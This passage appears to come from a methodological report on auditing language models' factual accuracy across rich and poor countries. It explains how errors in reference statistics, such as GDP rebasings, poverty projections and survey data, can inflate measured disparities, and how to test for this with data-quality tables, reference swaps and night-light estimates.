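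The grades have also been generous. In 2022 more than 85% of country teams rated their country's data adequate or broadly adequate, and the IMF's evaluators considered such ratings more favourable than the data warranted. Staff gave them partly because they worried about their relations with the governments concerned. The IMF has since added a fourth grade and the duty to explain, which should help, but some teams may still give a B to avoid giving a C.

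### Revisions as a measure of error

When a statistical office corrects a figure, the size of the change gives the error in the statistic's own units, which neither the SPI nor the IMF provides. The largest changes come from rebasing, which replaces an old base year with a newer one and usually adds better sources.

Ghana rebased in 2010 using new industrial census data, tax records and household surveys, which raised its estimated GDP by more than 60%. Three-quarters of the increase came from services, which the old accounts had undercounted. In 2014, Nigeria moved its base year from 1990 to 2010, and in 2025 it moved it again to 2019. Benin replaced its 2015 base year with 2023 in June 2026, and Noukpo (2026), in *Benin*, reports a 25.2% increase in GDP.

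| Rebasing | Increase in GDP | Old figure, if the new one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2010 | Over 60% | Over 37% too low |
| Nigeria, 2014 (GDP of 2010) | Almost 60% | About 37% too low |
| Nigeria, 2014 (GDP of 2013) | 89% | 47% too low |
| Nigeria, 2025 (GDP of 2019) | 41.7% | 29% too low |
| Nigeria, 2025 (GDP of 2024) | 35.4% | 26% too low |
| Benin, 2026 (GDP of 2023) | 25.2% | 20% too low |

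On WorldBench's error scale, a model that gave Nigeria's new 2019 figure would have an error of 0.29 against the old one. The gap in error between low-income and high-income countries in that benchmark was about 0.13. One indicator in one country can't produce a gap that large, but a group of countries with base years from the 1990s could noticeably change the gap on GDP questions.

All of these revisions are upward, because an old base year mostly leaves out new or unrecorded activity. The error is therefore a bias and won't average out across countries.

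The size of a revision is an imperfect measure of the error in the old figure, because part of the revision can come from a change in definition and the new figure can also be wrong. The most serious problem is that a country that never rebases has no revisions at all. Rwanda has moved its base year five times since 2009 (National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda, 2025), so a rule that marks countries down for revising often would rank it below a country that last updated its accounts in 1995. For a country without a recent rebasing, the table gives a rough idea of how large the undetected error might be, but newspapers and researchers pick out large revisions, so the typical one is probably smaller.

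### Poverty in Nigeria, projected and surveyed

For 2022, Nigeria has both a modelled poverty rate and one based on a later survey. The 2018/19 survey put 34.2% of Nigerians in extreme poverty. With no newer survey, the World Bank used GDP to project a rate of 34.8% for 2022. Prinsloo and Stacy report that this figure was revised to 41.8% after the 2022/23 survey. The projection therefore included only 0.6 points of a 7.6-point rise. A method that moves household spending in line with GDP will miss a rise in poverty if the poor do worse than average.

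The survey figure also has error. *Poverty in Nigeria in 2023* (Eigbiremolen, Lakner and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a different Nigerian survey, using the same poverty line. For 2018/19 that survey gives 37.1%, compared with the 34.2% above. For 2023/24 it gives 48.3%, though the fieldwork took place at different times and living conditions swung widely in 2023. The projection missed by 7 points, while the two surveys already differed by about 3 in a calmer year.

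The choice of poverty line matters about as much. The World Bank earlier estimated extreme poverty in Nigeria at 41.4% for 2017, using the same 2018/19 survey but a poverty line of $1.90 a day in 2011 prices. The 34.2% rate uses a line of $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. An auditor who treated the two figures as estimates of the same quantity would record a 7-point error, though most of the gap comes from the change of definition.

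As with Paraguay's population projection, a model that had learned the 34.8% figure would have looked more accurate than it was, at least until the survey data arrived. The new data also changed some regions' figures more than others. In 2025, the World Bank added the Nigerian data and made other changes to its method, which raised its estimate of the number of people worldwide in extreme poverty in 2024 by about 22 million, mostly because of Sub-Saharan Africa.

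### Levels can be wrong while growth is right

Angrist and colleagues seem to contradict all this, since they found that growth figures are no less accurate on average in developing countries. According to Goldberg's column, average growth rates from national accounts, household surveys and satellite data typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points or less.

Much of the contradiction disappears once we separate growth from levels. If a country's published GDP is 30% too low in every year, the published growth rate is exactly right, because the factor of 0.7 appears in both years and cancels:

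(0.7 × T₂) / (0.7 × T₁) = T₂ / T₁

Nigeria's 2025 rebasing comes close to this, because the correction was nearly the same each year. From 2019 to 2024 the new figures grow by 12.3% a year in current prices and the old ones by about 13.3%. So the old figures were off by a quarter or more in level but by about one percentage point in growth.

The errors may not cancel. The 2014 rebasing raised the 2010 figure by almost 60% and the 2013 figure by 89%, so the old figures understated growth in current prices by about six percentage points a year.

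The finding about growth is therefore reassuring for an audit of growth rates, but it has little bearing on an audit of GDP itself, such as WorldBench. Even for growth, a gap of 1.5 points matters if the true rate is 3%, and Goldberg notes that this could count as large for rich countries. The comparison also used average growth rates, and single-year rates may well be further off.

### Why a wider spread raises the gap by itself

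Angrist and colleagues found that growth estimates are more widely dispersed for developing countries. This harms an audit even if the errors average out to zero, because the auditor scores the absolute size of each gap, so positive and negative errors don't cancel.

Two countries might both grow by 4% every year. One country's statistical office publishes 3% in some years and 5% in others, while the other's publishes 1% or 7%. Both are right on average. A perfect model, which answers 4% every time, has an average absolute gap from the published figures of 1 point for the first country and 3 points for the second, so it looks three times as bad for the second.

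With an imperfect model the effect is smaller but doesn't vanish. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups of countries, the reference errors have one of 1 point in rich countries and 3 in poor ones, and all errors are unrelated, bell-shaped and centred on zero:

| | Rich countries | Poor countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, with sign | 0 | 0 | – |
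| Average absolute gap | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| RMS gap | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Model's own RMS error | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The squared-gap formula gives the values in the RMS row, √(2² + 1²) and √(2² + 3²). As models improve, the ratio of these values approaches 3, the ratio of the two reference errors.

A few very bad figures can have a similar effect. If 19 countries have a gap of 1 point and one has a gap of 20, the median gap is 1, the average is just under 2 and the RMS gap is 4.6. Angrist and colleagues suspect that a few outliers have shaped the bad reputation of developing countries' statistics. Outliers could shape an audit too, so the median is worth reporting next to the RMS gap. If the RMS gap shows a large disparity and the median shows none, a handful of items is probably responsible, and the auditor can look them up one by one.

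Asking for average growth over ten years instead of growth in one year also helps. If the yearly errors are unrelated, the error in the average has about a third of the spread of the error in a single year.

### Quality differs within a country

A single rating per country hides differences in quality among its statistics. India gets a C for national accounts but an A for both coverage and timeliness in trade and foreign payments. Its consumer price index comes out promptly every month but uses a basket of goods from 2011/12.

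Nigeria's accounts vary even more, within GDP alone. Based on the shares of GDP that the National Bureau of Statistics published before and after the 2025 rebasing, the 2019 estimate for crude oil and gas fell by about 4%, while the estimates rose by 16% for telecommunications, 58% for trade and 145% for real estate. The bureau reports increases of 458% for livestock and 843% for forestry after a new agricultural census.

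The order makes sense because a few large companies produce oil and phone services and keep accounts, while herders, landlords and people who cut wood mostly don't. An auditor could have scored a model against the old figure for Nigerian oil with little worry, but the old figure for livestock was less than a fifth of the new one. Nigeria's overall capacity score doesn't distinguish between the two sectors.

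### Building the quality table

The practical answer is a table with one row for each country and indicator in the audit. For a large audit it is enough to fill in the full row for the countries that matter most to the comparison, plus a random sample of the rest. These are the things worth recording:

| Column | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Edition and status (provisional, revised, final, estimated or projected) | Estimates and projections are more likely to change |
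| How the office made the figure for that year | A count or a survey is usually better than a projection |
| Year of the newest source data | Distance from the reference year is where projections go wrong |
| Base year (for GDP) | Old base years tend to make GDP too low |
| Size of the last large revision | The only column in the units of the statistic |
| IMF grade for the sector, with the reason | The overall grade mixes sectors |
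| SPI score for data sources | A fallback where nothing better exists |
| Disagreement between publishers | A prompt to check units, years and editions |

Makana and Dombaxi, who write for the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), recommend stating a GDP figure's status, source, year and release date whenever the figure is used. The status column can be hard to fill. UNECA's *Comparability of Africa's GDP Statistics Among National and International Outlets* (2026) used an IMF database that mixes past data, staff estimates and projections, and the available labels were too incomplete to separate them.

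The same brief shows how to treat the last column. UNECA compared local-currency GDP figures from national offices with those from the World Bank, the IMF and the UN, for 54 African countries from 2010 to 2024. The share of comparisons that differed by at least 3% ranged from 30.2% for the World Bank to 36.9% for the UN. In nine countries, more than half of all possible comparisons differed by that much, and those gaps averaged about 52.6%. UNECA treats very large gaps as a reason to check for mismatched currency units, years or editions, not as proof that one side has poor data. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because international databases often republish the national figure.

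The next step is to turn each row into a rating. It helps to tie the ratings to the gap that the audit measured. An unrelated reference error below a third of that gap hardly changes it. A workable set of rules is:

- **Strong:** the office counted, surveyed or recorded the quantity within about two years of the reference year, and the likely error is below a third of the typical gap.
- **Fair:** the source data or base year are less than ten years old, and no evidence suggests an error as large as the gap.
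- **Weak:** the figure is a projection or modelled estimate from old data, the base year is more than ten years old, or a later revision was as large as the gap.
- **Unknown:** nobody has documented how the figure came about.

The ten-year limit follows the IMF handbook, which gives five to ten years as good practice for updating a base year. The other cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the auditor should fix them before looking at the model's scores and then check whether the conclusions survive different ones. For a model with a typical gap of about 20%, some rows would look like this:

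| Figure | How the office made it | Newest main source | Evidence on error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, GDP 2024, old series | Moved forward from base year | 2010 | New figure 35% higher | Weak |
| Nigeria, GDP 2024, new series | Moved forward from base year | 2019, with a 2023 household survey | None yet | Fair |
| Nigeria, poverty 2022, projected | Survey moved forward with GDP | 2018/19 | Later survey 7 points higher | Weak |
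| Nigeria, poverty 2022, surveyed | Household survey | 2022/23 | Two surveys differed by 3 points in 2018/19 | Strong |
| India, GDP, series in use in 2025 | Moved forward from base year | 2011/12 | IMF grade C, no error size | Weak |
| India, population 2025 | Projection | 2011 census | None | Weak |
| India, goods exports 2025 | Trade records | 2025 | IMF grade A for coverage | Strong |

The ratings don't measure how far off a reference figure is. India's population is rated "weak", but the projection may be quite accurate, and a new census could show that the rating was too harsh. "Weak" means that the figure isn't reliable enough to judge a model that is off by 20%.

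It also helps to mark every figure that comes from a model or projection, because shared error can make the gap on such figures too small. So an auditor who sees many weak references for poor countries can't assume that the true disparity is smaller than the measured one.

Once the rows are complete, the auditor counts the ratings in each subgroup. If 5% of the high-income items and 8% of the low-income items are weak, errors in the reference are unlikely to explain a large disparity, unless the few weak figures are extremely wrong. If the shares are 5% and 45%, the measured disparity can't yet support a claim about the model's accuracy. The auditor counts unrated items separately instead of giving them the group's average rating, because offices that document nothing probably don't produce statistics of average quality.

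## Testing whether the disparity survives on facts that are well measured everywhere

Data-quality ratings show where the reference is weak, but not how much of a disparity the weak figures cause. An auditor can get some evidence of this without estimating the reference's error by repeating the comparison on facts that every country measures well, scoring the same answers against a different agency's figures, or checking whether, among countries of similar income, the disparity is larger where the data are worse.

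| Test | Suggests model error | Suggests reference error | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-measured facts | The disparity is as large on well-measured facts as on badly measured ones | The disparity appears only on badly measured facts | Badly measured facts are harder to guess or rarer online |
| Reference swap | The disparity stays the same, although the two sources differ | The disparity changes, mostly through the group with weak data | The sources use different definitions or years, or one copies the other |
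| Same-income comparison | The gap is unrelated to data quality | The gap grows as data quality falls | Countries with weak data also have less text online |

### Parliamentary seats and unemployment rates

Women's share of seats in parliament requires only a simple count, which Chad's parliament can make as accurately as Norway's. The World Bank's *Indicator* page on this statistic defines it as the number of seats women hold divided by all seats, with no weighting. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, compiles the figures. According to its *About data* page, it asks the parliaments themselves, and since 2019 it has built up a network of parliamentary staff who report changes.

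Unemployment is much harder to measure. Many countries don't run a labour force survey every year, so the International Labour Organization (ILO) fills the missing years with statistical models. Our World in Data's *Unemployment rate* (2025) repeats the ILO's warning against using these imputed figures, which do not come from national data, to compare or rank countries. The World Bank's *Indicator* page on unemployment adds that the ILO uses them only to calculate regional and global totals. An audit that compares unemployment errors between rich and poor countries may therefore be using imputed figures in the way the ILO warns against.

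Errors in maternal mortality figures can be very large. The international estimate for Nigeria in 2023 is 993 deaths per 100,000 live births, and *The Tortuous Road to Ending Preventable Maternal Deaths in Nigeria* gives an uncertainty interval of 718 to 1,540, which is 28% below the estimate to 55% above it. *Quality of maternal health services in Lagos, Nigeria* cites the same 993 and a figure of about 512 for 2018. The death rate is unlikely to have nearly doubled in five years, so the two figures probably come from different methods. On WorldBench's scale, a model that answered 512 would have an error of 0.48 against 993, which is also the average error on that benchmark for low-income countries.

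WorldBench includes all three of these statistics. Moayeri and colleagues found disparities on all 11 indicators, so at least part of the overall disparity probably comes from the models. But carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment seemed to contribute most to it. At least two of these are hard to measure in poor countries, where much of the renewable energy is firewood that nobody meters. Reference error would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty.

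Suppose a model's average error on parliamentary seats is 0.20 for rich countries and 0.30 for poor ones, and its average error on unemployment is 0.25 for rich countries and 0.50 for poor ones. The disparity of 0.10 on seats comes from the model. The disparity on unemployment is 0.25, and the extra 0.15 could come from errors in the reference data or from poor countries' unemployment rates being harder to know.

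The difficulty of a single indicator, such as electricity access, can vary greatly between countries. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can correctly answer 100% for Denmark without country-specific data, but it needs such data for Chad. In WorldBench, errors on this question tended to be larger where access was lower (a correlation of −0.35).

An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing well-measured facts on which the model's error for rich countries is about as large as it is on the doubtful facts. Scoring percentages in percentage points also helps. On WorldBench's scale, guessing 10% when the true share of women in parliament is 5% gives an error of 0.5, while guessing 45% when it is 40% gives 0.11, although both guesses are 5 points too high. The question should also name a date, because women's share of seats varied more between years than any other WorldBench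 indicator.

News events are another source of facts that do not depend on a statistical office. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests nine models on over 23,000 questions about events in 22 countries and worldwide, written from news articles and other sources that Wikipedia cites. For events before 2023, which all the models should have been able to learn about, accuracy for nine countries was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Accuracy rose with a country's GDP (rank correlation 0.73). The model that graded the answers disagreed with a human on 11.5% of a sample of 200, which is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

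Events in the Democratic Republic of Congo presumably get less coverage online than events in the United States. This would explain why a model knows less about them, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for model error. Online coverage confounds the test only when an auditor compares two kinds of fact. A disparity may be larger on unemployment than on seats simply because poor countries' unemployment rates appear in fewer places.

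Facts that aren't statistics can also be poorly measured. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of items taken from Wikipedia and finds the lowest scores on African and Asian content. If Wikipedia's lists for those regions are less complete, a model can lose points for correct answers missing from them.

### NaijaFacts: questions that name the survey

Afolabi and colleagues built NaijaFacts to distinguish a model's failure to recall a Nigerian fact from its failure to handle the language of the question. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Nigerian languages about population and health statistics and translated them into English. The researchers then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, with small changes where a direct substitution would sound odd. Each model answered 1,500 questions across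 the three countries and five languages.

They tested six large models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5) and two small ones adapted to African languages. Claude Opus 5 also judged every answer right or wrong, accepting differences in rounding such as 89% for 88.9%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Language of the question | Nigeria | UK | US | Nigeria as a share of UK |
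|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 0.41 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17.5 | 44.9 | 44.2 | 0.39 |
| Hausa | 15.1 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 0.43 |
| Igbo | 13.2 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 0.39 |
| Yorùbá | 11.2 | 27.5 | 26.6 | 0.41 |

The three strongest models reached 66–79% on the British and American questions, but no model got more than 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language. When the researchers asked questions in a Nigerian language and requested answers in English, average accuracy changed by less than 2 points. So the models mostly lacked the facts rather than the ability to express them.

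Reference error can explain very little of the 30-point gap in English if the target is the published figure. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 draw on the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, a national household survey, and 8 on census documents. The questions name the edition, so a reference answer could be wrong only if the published number was miscopied. If copying errors were unrelated to what the models knew, about 60% of the Nigerian reference answers would have to be wrong to lower measured accuracy from a true 50% to 20%. Even if every error fell on a question the models answered correctly, 30 of the 100 reference answers would have to be wrong. Neither error rate is plausible for answers that experts took from a published report.

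The other 11 questions name no edition and appear to be the same 11 that are about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for. Models got 59.8% of those right across all five languages, compared with 8.6% on the questions from the 2024 survey. Even if every answer marked wrong on those 11 questions were right, Nigeria's overall score would rise by only about 4 points.

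Comparing scores across languages can't separate model error from reference error. Nigeria's score is about 0.4 times the British one in every language. That would happen either if models knew 40% as many facts about Nigeria as about the UK, or if they knew equally many but 60% of the Nigerian answer key were wrong, because a wrong key removes the same share of correct answers in every language. For the same reason, reference error hardly affects the *proportional* loss from English to Yorùbá, which is 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US.

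Matching the wording of the questions doesn't make their answers equally well known. Most of the Nigerian answers come from a single 2025 report, published after the release of at least one of the tested models, while the British and American answers come from many releases. Afolabi and colleagues argue that recency isn't the cause, since models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2%), but only three questions draw on that census. The researchers also found the British and American answers with an AI research assistant, and native speakers then checked them. Figures that such a tool can find on the web were probably in the models' training data. The models are worse at reproducing published Nigerian figures, but the gap may overstate how much worse they are on equally prominent facts.

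The claim that models know less about *Nigeria* is harder to support. Nigeria's fertility rate is estimated from a household survey, while Britain registers nearly every birth. A model that gave Nigeria's true rate could be marked wrong because it differed from the survey's estimate. Right-or-wrong scores don't show how many wrong answers were close, but Afolabi and colleagues released every answer, so an auditor can rescore them by their distance from the reference value.

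The extension to Africa's 54 countries contains 6,689 questions, all in English, and only Claude Opus 5 answered them. Programs fetched the statistics from the World Bank and from the Demographic and Health Surveys programme, which supports household surveys in developing countries. Each indicator comes from a single source, so that disagreements between the two sources, such as on fertility rates, don't look like differences between countries. The chosen source may still be less accurate for some countries.

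Claude Opus 5 answered 97.7% of the questions about politics correctly, 95.8% of those about culture and 26.0% of those about statistics. A model that scores 96% on a topic can't show much of a disparity there, whatever the cause, so the high scores don't establish that the disparity disappears on facts that are known exactly, such as a country's capital or president. The test needs facts that are certain and also hard enough for the model to get some of them wrong. The number of women in a given parliament on a given date is a better choice than the name of the capital.

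### Swapping the reference

An auditor can also score the same model answers against a second source. This is most useful when the two sources disagree for one subgroup and agree for the other, as mortality estimates do. The Global Burden of Disease project revised its mortality estimates in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. For sub-Saharan Africa, the new death rates for children aged 5 to 14 were on average 87% higher than in the previous round, and those for women aged 15 to 29 were 61% higher. The estimates hardly changed for countries that register deaths well.

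A model that had learned the old figures would have almost no error in either group when scored against them. Against the new figures, it would still be nearly right for countries with good registration, but its error on WorldBench's scale would be about 0.47 for an African country whose child death rate was revised upward by the average amount. The entire disparity would come from the change in reference figures. The model could still be inaccurate for Africa, since it may share the old figures' mistakes.

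If the disparity barely changes after a swap, the auditor should first check that the sources differ, since replacing a national figure with a copy of itself doesn't test anything. For unemployment, Our World in Data's *Availability of unemployment estimates by source* compares each country's national figure with the ILO's modelled one for each year and treats a difference below 0.1 percentage points as agreement. An auditor can use this to limit the swap to countries where the two figures differ. This would exclude a few countries in conflict, including Sudan and Ukraine, because they have no recent modelled figure.

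A model may also have learned its answers from one of the two sources. If its answers are closer to the World Bank's numbers than to a national office's, the reason may be that the World Bank's numbers are more common online. The size of the gap is therefore not a good way to choose between references.

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, came close to running this test on a very different kind of fact, coauthorship. They asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to name the top coauthors of 1,596 researchers, half of them highly cited, from ten disciplines and eight world regions. They scored the answers against Google Scholar, where researchers manage their own lists of coauthors, and OpenAlex, which has much broader coverage. The score was meant to measure the share of a researcher's coauthors whose surnames the model gave.

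Overall, the models did better on highly cited researchers whichever database was the reference. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for them and 0.35 for the others against OpenAlex, and 0.21 and 0.09 against Google Scholar. The regional results varied more with the choice of database. With OpenAlex, DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral both did significantly better on highly cited researchers in all eight regions. With Google Scholar, the advantage was not statistically significant for DeepSeek R1 in Sub-Saharan Africa or for Mixtral in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi take this to mean that the models' training data represent less-cited researchers in those regions relatively well, but that conclusion depends on using Google Scholar.

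Google Scholar and OpenAlex probably differ mainly in how many coauthors they include. Google Scholar lists 15 per researcher on average and OpenAlex lists 172. The average overlap, measured as the names on both lists divided by the names on either, is 0.08. Lists of 15 and 172 names can't overlap by more than about 0.09, so most of Google Scholar's names are probably in OpenAlex too.

The scoring method probably matters more. For OpenAlex, Kalhor and Mashhadi divided the number of matches by the smaller of the two coauthor counts, which will usually be Google Scholar's. If Google Scholar lists ten coauthors and the model names ten people, two of them on that list and seven in OpenAlex, the same answer scores 0.2 against Google Scholar and 0.7 against OpenAlex. DeepSeek R1's scores on highly cited researchers were close to these.

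The scoring could also create regional differences by itself. A surname counted as a match if it was more than 60% similar to one on the list, so "Yang" would count as "Wang". Regions where short surnames are common will get more chance matches, especially against a long list. When the researchers raised the threshold to 90%, DeepSeek R1's average score against OpenAlex fell from 0.54 to 0.23. They also excluded answers with no support in the reference data, so the choice of database could affect which answers they scored.

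A change from "significant" to "not significant" is weak evidence. Each region had about 100 highly cited and 100 less-cited researchers before exclusions, and the lower scores against Google Scholar make a difference harder to detect. An auditor who swaps references should calculate how much the disparity itself changed, with an uncertainty interval. The instruction to name "top" coauthors is also a problem because neither database defines who counts as one.

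### Comparing countries with similar incomes

Richer countries usually have better data, so a larger gap in countries with weak data may only reflect the model doing worse on poor countries. Comparing countries with similar incomes removes much of the effect of income. In a large audit, a regression can instead estimate how the gap changes with data quality while holding income constant.

The countries listed earlier, whose data are much better or worse than their income would predict, allow a rough test. In the 54-country extension of NaijaFacts, Claude Opus 5 scored 39.8% on Burkina Faso and 36.0% on Senegal, whose data are better than expected, for an average of 37.9%. It scored 39.2% on Equatorial Guinea and 30.8% on Libya, whose data are worse, for an average of 35.0%. Data quality therefore made little difference here, but four countries are too few to be conclusive, and about a fifth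 of the questions concern politics and culture.

The main difficulty is that a government that publishes few statistics also gives journalists and researchers less to write about. The model would then have less text about that country to learn from, and the gap would rise as data quality falls even if every published figure were exact. To correct for this, the auditor can subtract each country's gap on well-measured facts from its gap on badly measured ones, provided both are on the same scale, and check whether the difference rises as data quality falls. A country with little text written about it will have a large gap on both kinds of fact, while reference error affects mainly the badly measured ones. The difference can stay flat if the model and the reference share errors, so a flat result doesn't show that the reference is accurate.

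In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) use a survey as the reference. In the Gallup World Poll, people in 125 countries had estimated what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger had four models predict the average estimate in each country. Given information about each country, including how many people were willing to give, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by about 5 percentage points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 5 to 7, GPT-4o mini by about 13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 15.

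All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet. GDP per person accounted for 11–27% of the variation in a model's error between countries, and internet use for 8–24%. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to uneven training data. But they estimated the two relationships separately and included no measure of each country's survey quality, so their analysis can't rule out reference error.

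The survey's sampling error is easy to bound. The median sample was 1,000 people per country. Even if half of them had answered 0% and the other half 100%, the standard error of the average would be only 1.6 points, before allowing for weighting. Squared, that is at most about a tenth of Claude's squared error. Because samples were of similar size nearly everywhere, sampling error should add about the same amount in rich and poor countries.

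Other survey errors could still vary with income. People may understand a question about percentages differently depending on their schooling, and translations of it may differ. The survey also treated "don't know" and refusals as missing data, so if more people in poorer countries gave no number, the average there would describe a more selective group.

Comparing the four models gives some evidence against the survey as the main cause. All four were compared with the same survey, so any survey error unrelated to the models' own errors adds the same amount to each model's squared gap in a given country. Survey error should therefore account for a larger share of the pattern in the most accurate model. The relationship with income was steepest for Gemini, the least accurate of the four, which means that much of Gemini's pattern must come from its own errors.

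Part of that pattern may come from the difficulty of the question. In most countries people underestimate how many others would give, by 29 points on average, but Gemini predicted an average underestimate of only 14 points. The 15-point gap is about the size of its average error. A model like this does worst where people's guesses are furthest from reality, and several Western European countries had smaller misperceptions than Guinea or Afghanistan. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that all four models it tested also understated differences in life satisfaction between countries. After adjusting for individual traits such as income and health, the actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, and the predicted range was much narrower. Models whose predictions for every country are too close to a typical value will make larger errors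 on unusual countries, even if the survey data are perfect.

An auditor would complete the same-income test on the climate data by adding each country's share of missing answers and the precision of its sample to the regression on GDP and internet use. If the link with income then weakened, survey quality would probably be part of the explanation. Powdthavee and Geiger provide their analysis scripts, but only someone with access to Gallup's restricted individual responses could run this test.

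## Estimating numeric reference error from a second and third source

Swapping references or comparing countries with similar incomes can show that reference error probably contributes to a disparity. To correct the disparity, an auditor also needs to know how large the reference's error typically is in each subgroup. When several sources report the same quantity, the auditor can often estimate this from how much the sources disagree.

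The calculation uses the variance of each error, which is its average squared distance from its mean. If the mean error is zero, the variance is the square of the RMS error. The variance of the reference's error is σ_R², and that of the model's error is σ_M². Errors here are fractions of the true value, so a variance of 0.04 with zero mean error is an RMS error of 20%.

### Why two sources are not enough

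Suppose the auditor has the published figure R and a second source S, such as a survey by another organisation, which misses the true value T by e_S. As in the gap between model and reference, T cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the difference is

var(R − S) = σ_R² + σ_S²

If the reference and a second source have independent errors, their mean squared difference gives only the sum of their mean squared errors. If they typically differ by 25%, that sum is 0.0625. The reference could be off by 20% and the second source by 15%, or the other way round, or one could be perfect and the other off by 25%. If the model's RMS gap from the reference is 22.4%, a squared gap of 0.05, the model's own error could be anything from zero to 22.4%, depending on how the 0.0625 is split.

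There seems to be a way out. If neither error is related to the true value, the covariance of R and S across countries equals the variance of T, because the truth is all that the two sources have in common. Then

σ_R² = var(R) − cov(R, S)

But this works only if S rises by exactly 1% whenever the truth rises by 1%. Suppose the log of the true values has a variance of 1 across countries, and the reference's error variance is 0.04. If S rises by only 0.9% for each 1%, the covariance is 0.9 and the formula gives an error variance of 1.04 − 0.9 = 0.14, which implies an error of 37% instead of 20%. If S rises by 1.1%, the formula gives −0.06, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. Modelled estimates are especially likely to break this condition, since they tend to lie too close to the average of similar countries.

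So two sources need an assumption from outside the data. Economists have thought hardest about which one to make in work on economic growth.

### Official growth and night lights

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, used the brightness of the Earth at night as a second source. American military weather satellites have recorded it since the 1970s, with a digital archive from 1992. Because people use more light as they get richer, growth in brightness should follow growth in output. The model has two equations for each country:

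z = y + ε_z

x = βy + ε_x

Here y is true growth, z is officially measured growth and x is growth in light. β is the percentage by which light grows when output grows by 1%. The error ε_z is the reference error. The error ε_x covers faults in the satellite data and differences in what a country produces, since a steelworks gives off more light than a software firm with the same output. Henderson and colleagues assume that ε_z and ε_x are unrelated. The data then provide three equations:

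var(z) = σ_y² + σ_z²

var(x) = β²σ_y² + σ_x²

cov(x, z) = βσ_y²

There are four unknowns: σ_y², σ_z², σ_x² and β. To get a fourth equation, Henderson and colleagues assume a value for the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as the share of the variance in official growth that is real:

φ = σ_y² / (σ_y² + σ_z²)

They apply this to the growth of 113 low- and middle-income countries between 1992/93 and 2005/06. The World Bank had rated these countries' statistics on a scale from 0 to 10. The 30 countries rated 3 or below form the bad-data group and the other 83 form the good-data group. Henderson and colleagues assume that φ is 0.9 for the good-data group and that the two groups differ only in σ_z².

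The variance of official growth in the good-data group is about 0.060, so the variance of true growth, σ_y², is 0.9 × 0.060 = 0.054 and the error variance, σ_z², is 0.006. In the bad-data group, the variance of official growth is about 0.091. Since true growth is assumed to vary equally in both groups, the remaining 0.037 must be error, and φ is only 0.59. Dividing the standard deviations of the errors by 13 years shows that official growth is typically off by about 0.6 percentage points a year in good-data countries and 1.5 in bad-data ones.

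Henderson and colleagues then combine official growth with the growth that lights predict. The weight on official growth that makes the combination most accurate is

λ = (φ − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between official growth and growth in light. This gives official growth a weight of 0.85 in good-data countries. In bad-data countries the weights are roughly equal, at 0.48 for official growth and 0.52 for lights. Myanmar's official growth of 10.0% a year falls to 6.5%, because the lights suggest only 3.3%. Burundi's official decline of 0.7% a year becomes growth of 1.1%.

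All of this depends on the assumed 0.9. Henderson and colleagues report how the weights change with other values, and the implied errors follow from the variances above:

| Assumed φ, good-data countries | Official error, good data (points a year) | Official error, bad data (points a year) | Weight on official growth, good data | Weight on official growth, bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
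| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The ratio between the two groups' errors can take almost any value, but the difference between their error variances is 0.091 − 0.060 = 0.031 in every row. This is useful for an audit because, if the model's errors are unrelated to the reference's, an auditor can subtract the difference in reference variance from the difference in squared gaps without choosing φ.

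The auditor still has to assume that true growth varies equally in both groups. The bad-data group includes Liberia, Angola and Burundi, which all had civil wars in this period. If wars and recoveries made true growth more varied there, the method counts some of that real variation as reference error and makes the model look better on those countries than it is. Growth in light gives a rough check, because it should also vary more in the bad-data group if true growth does.

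### Where lights do not help

Chen and Nordhaus (2010), in *The Value of Luminosity Data as a Proxy for Economic Statistics*, used a similar model but assumed the size of the error in official output for each of five grades of country, rather than a signal-to-noise ratio. For the United States, they based this error on the mismatch between GDP measured by income and by spending, and for other countries mostly on revisions between two editions of an international database. For grade E, which covers countries with almost no working statistical system, they relied on their judgement.

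| Grade | Countries | Assumed error in one year's growth (points) | Weight on official growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| B | 13 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| C | 103 | 3 | 0.98 |
| D | 26 | 5 | 0.89 |
| E | 9 | 6 | 0.47 |

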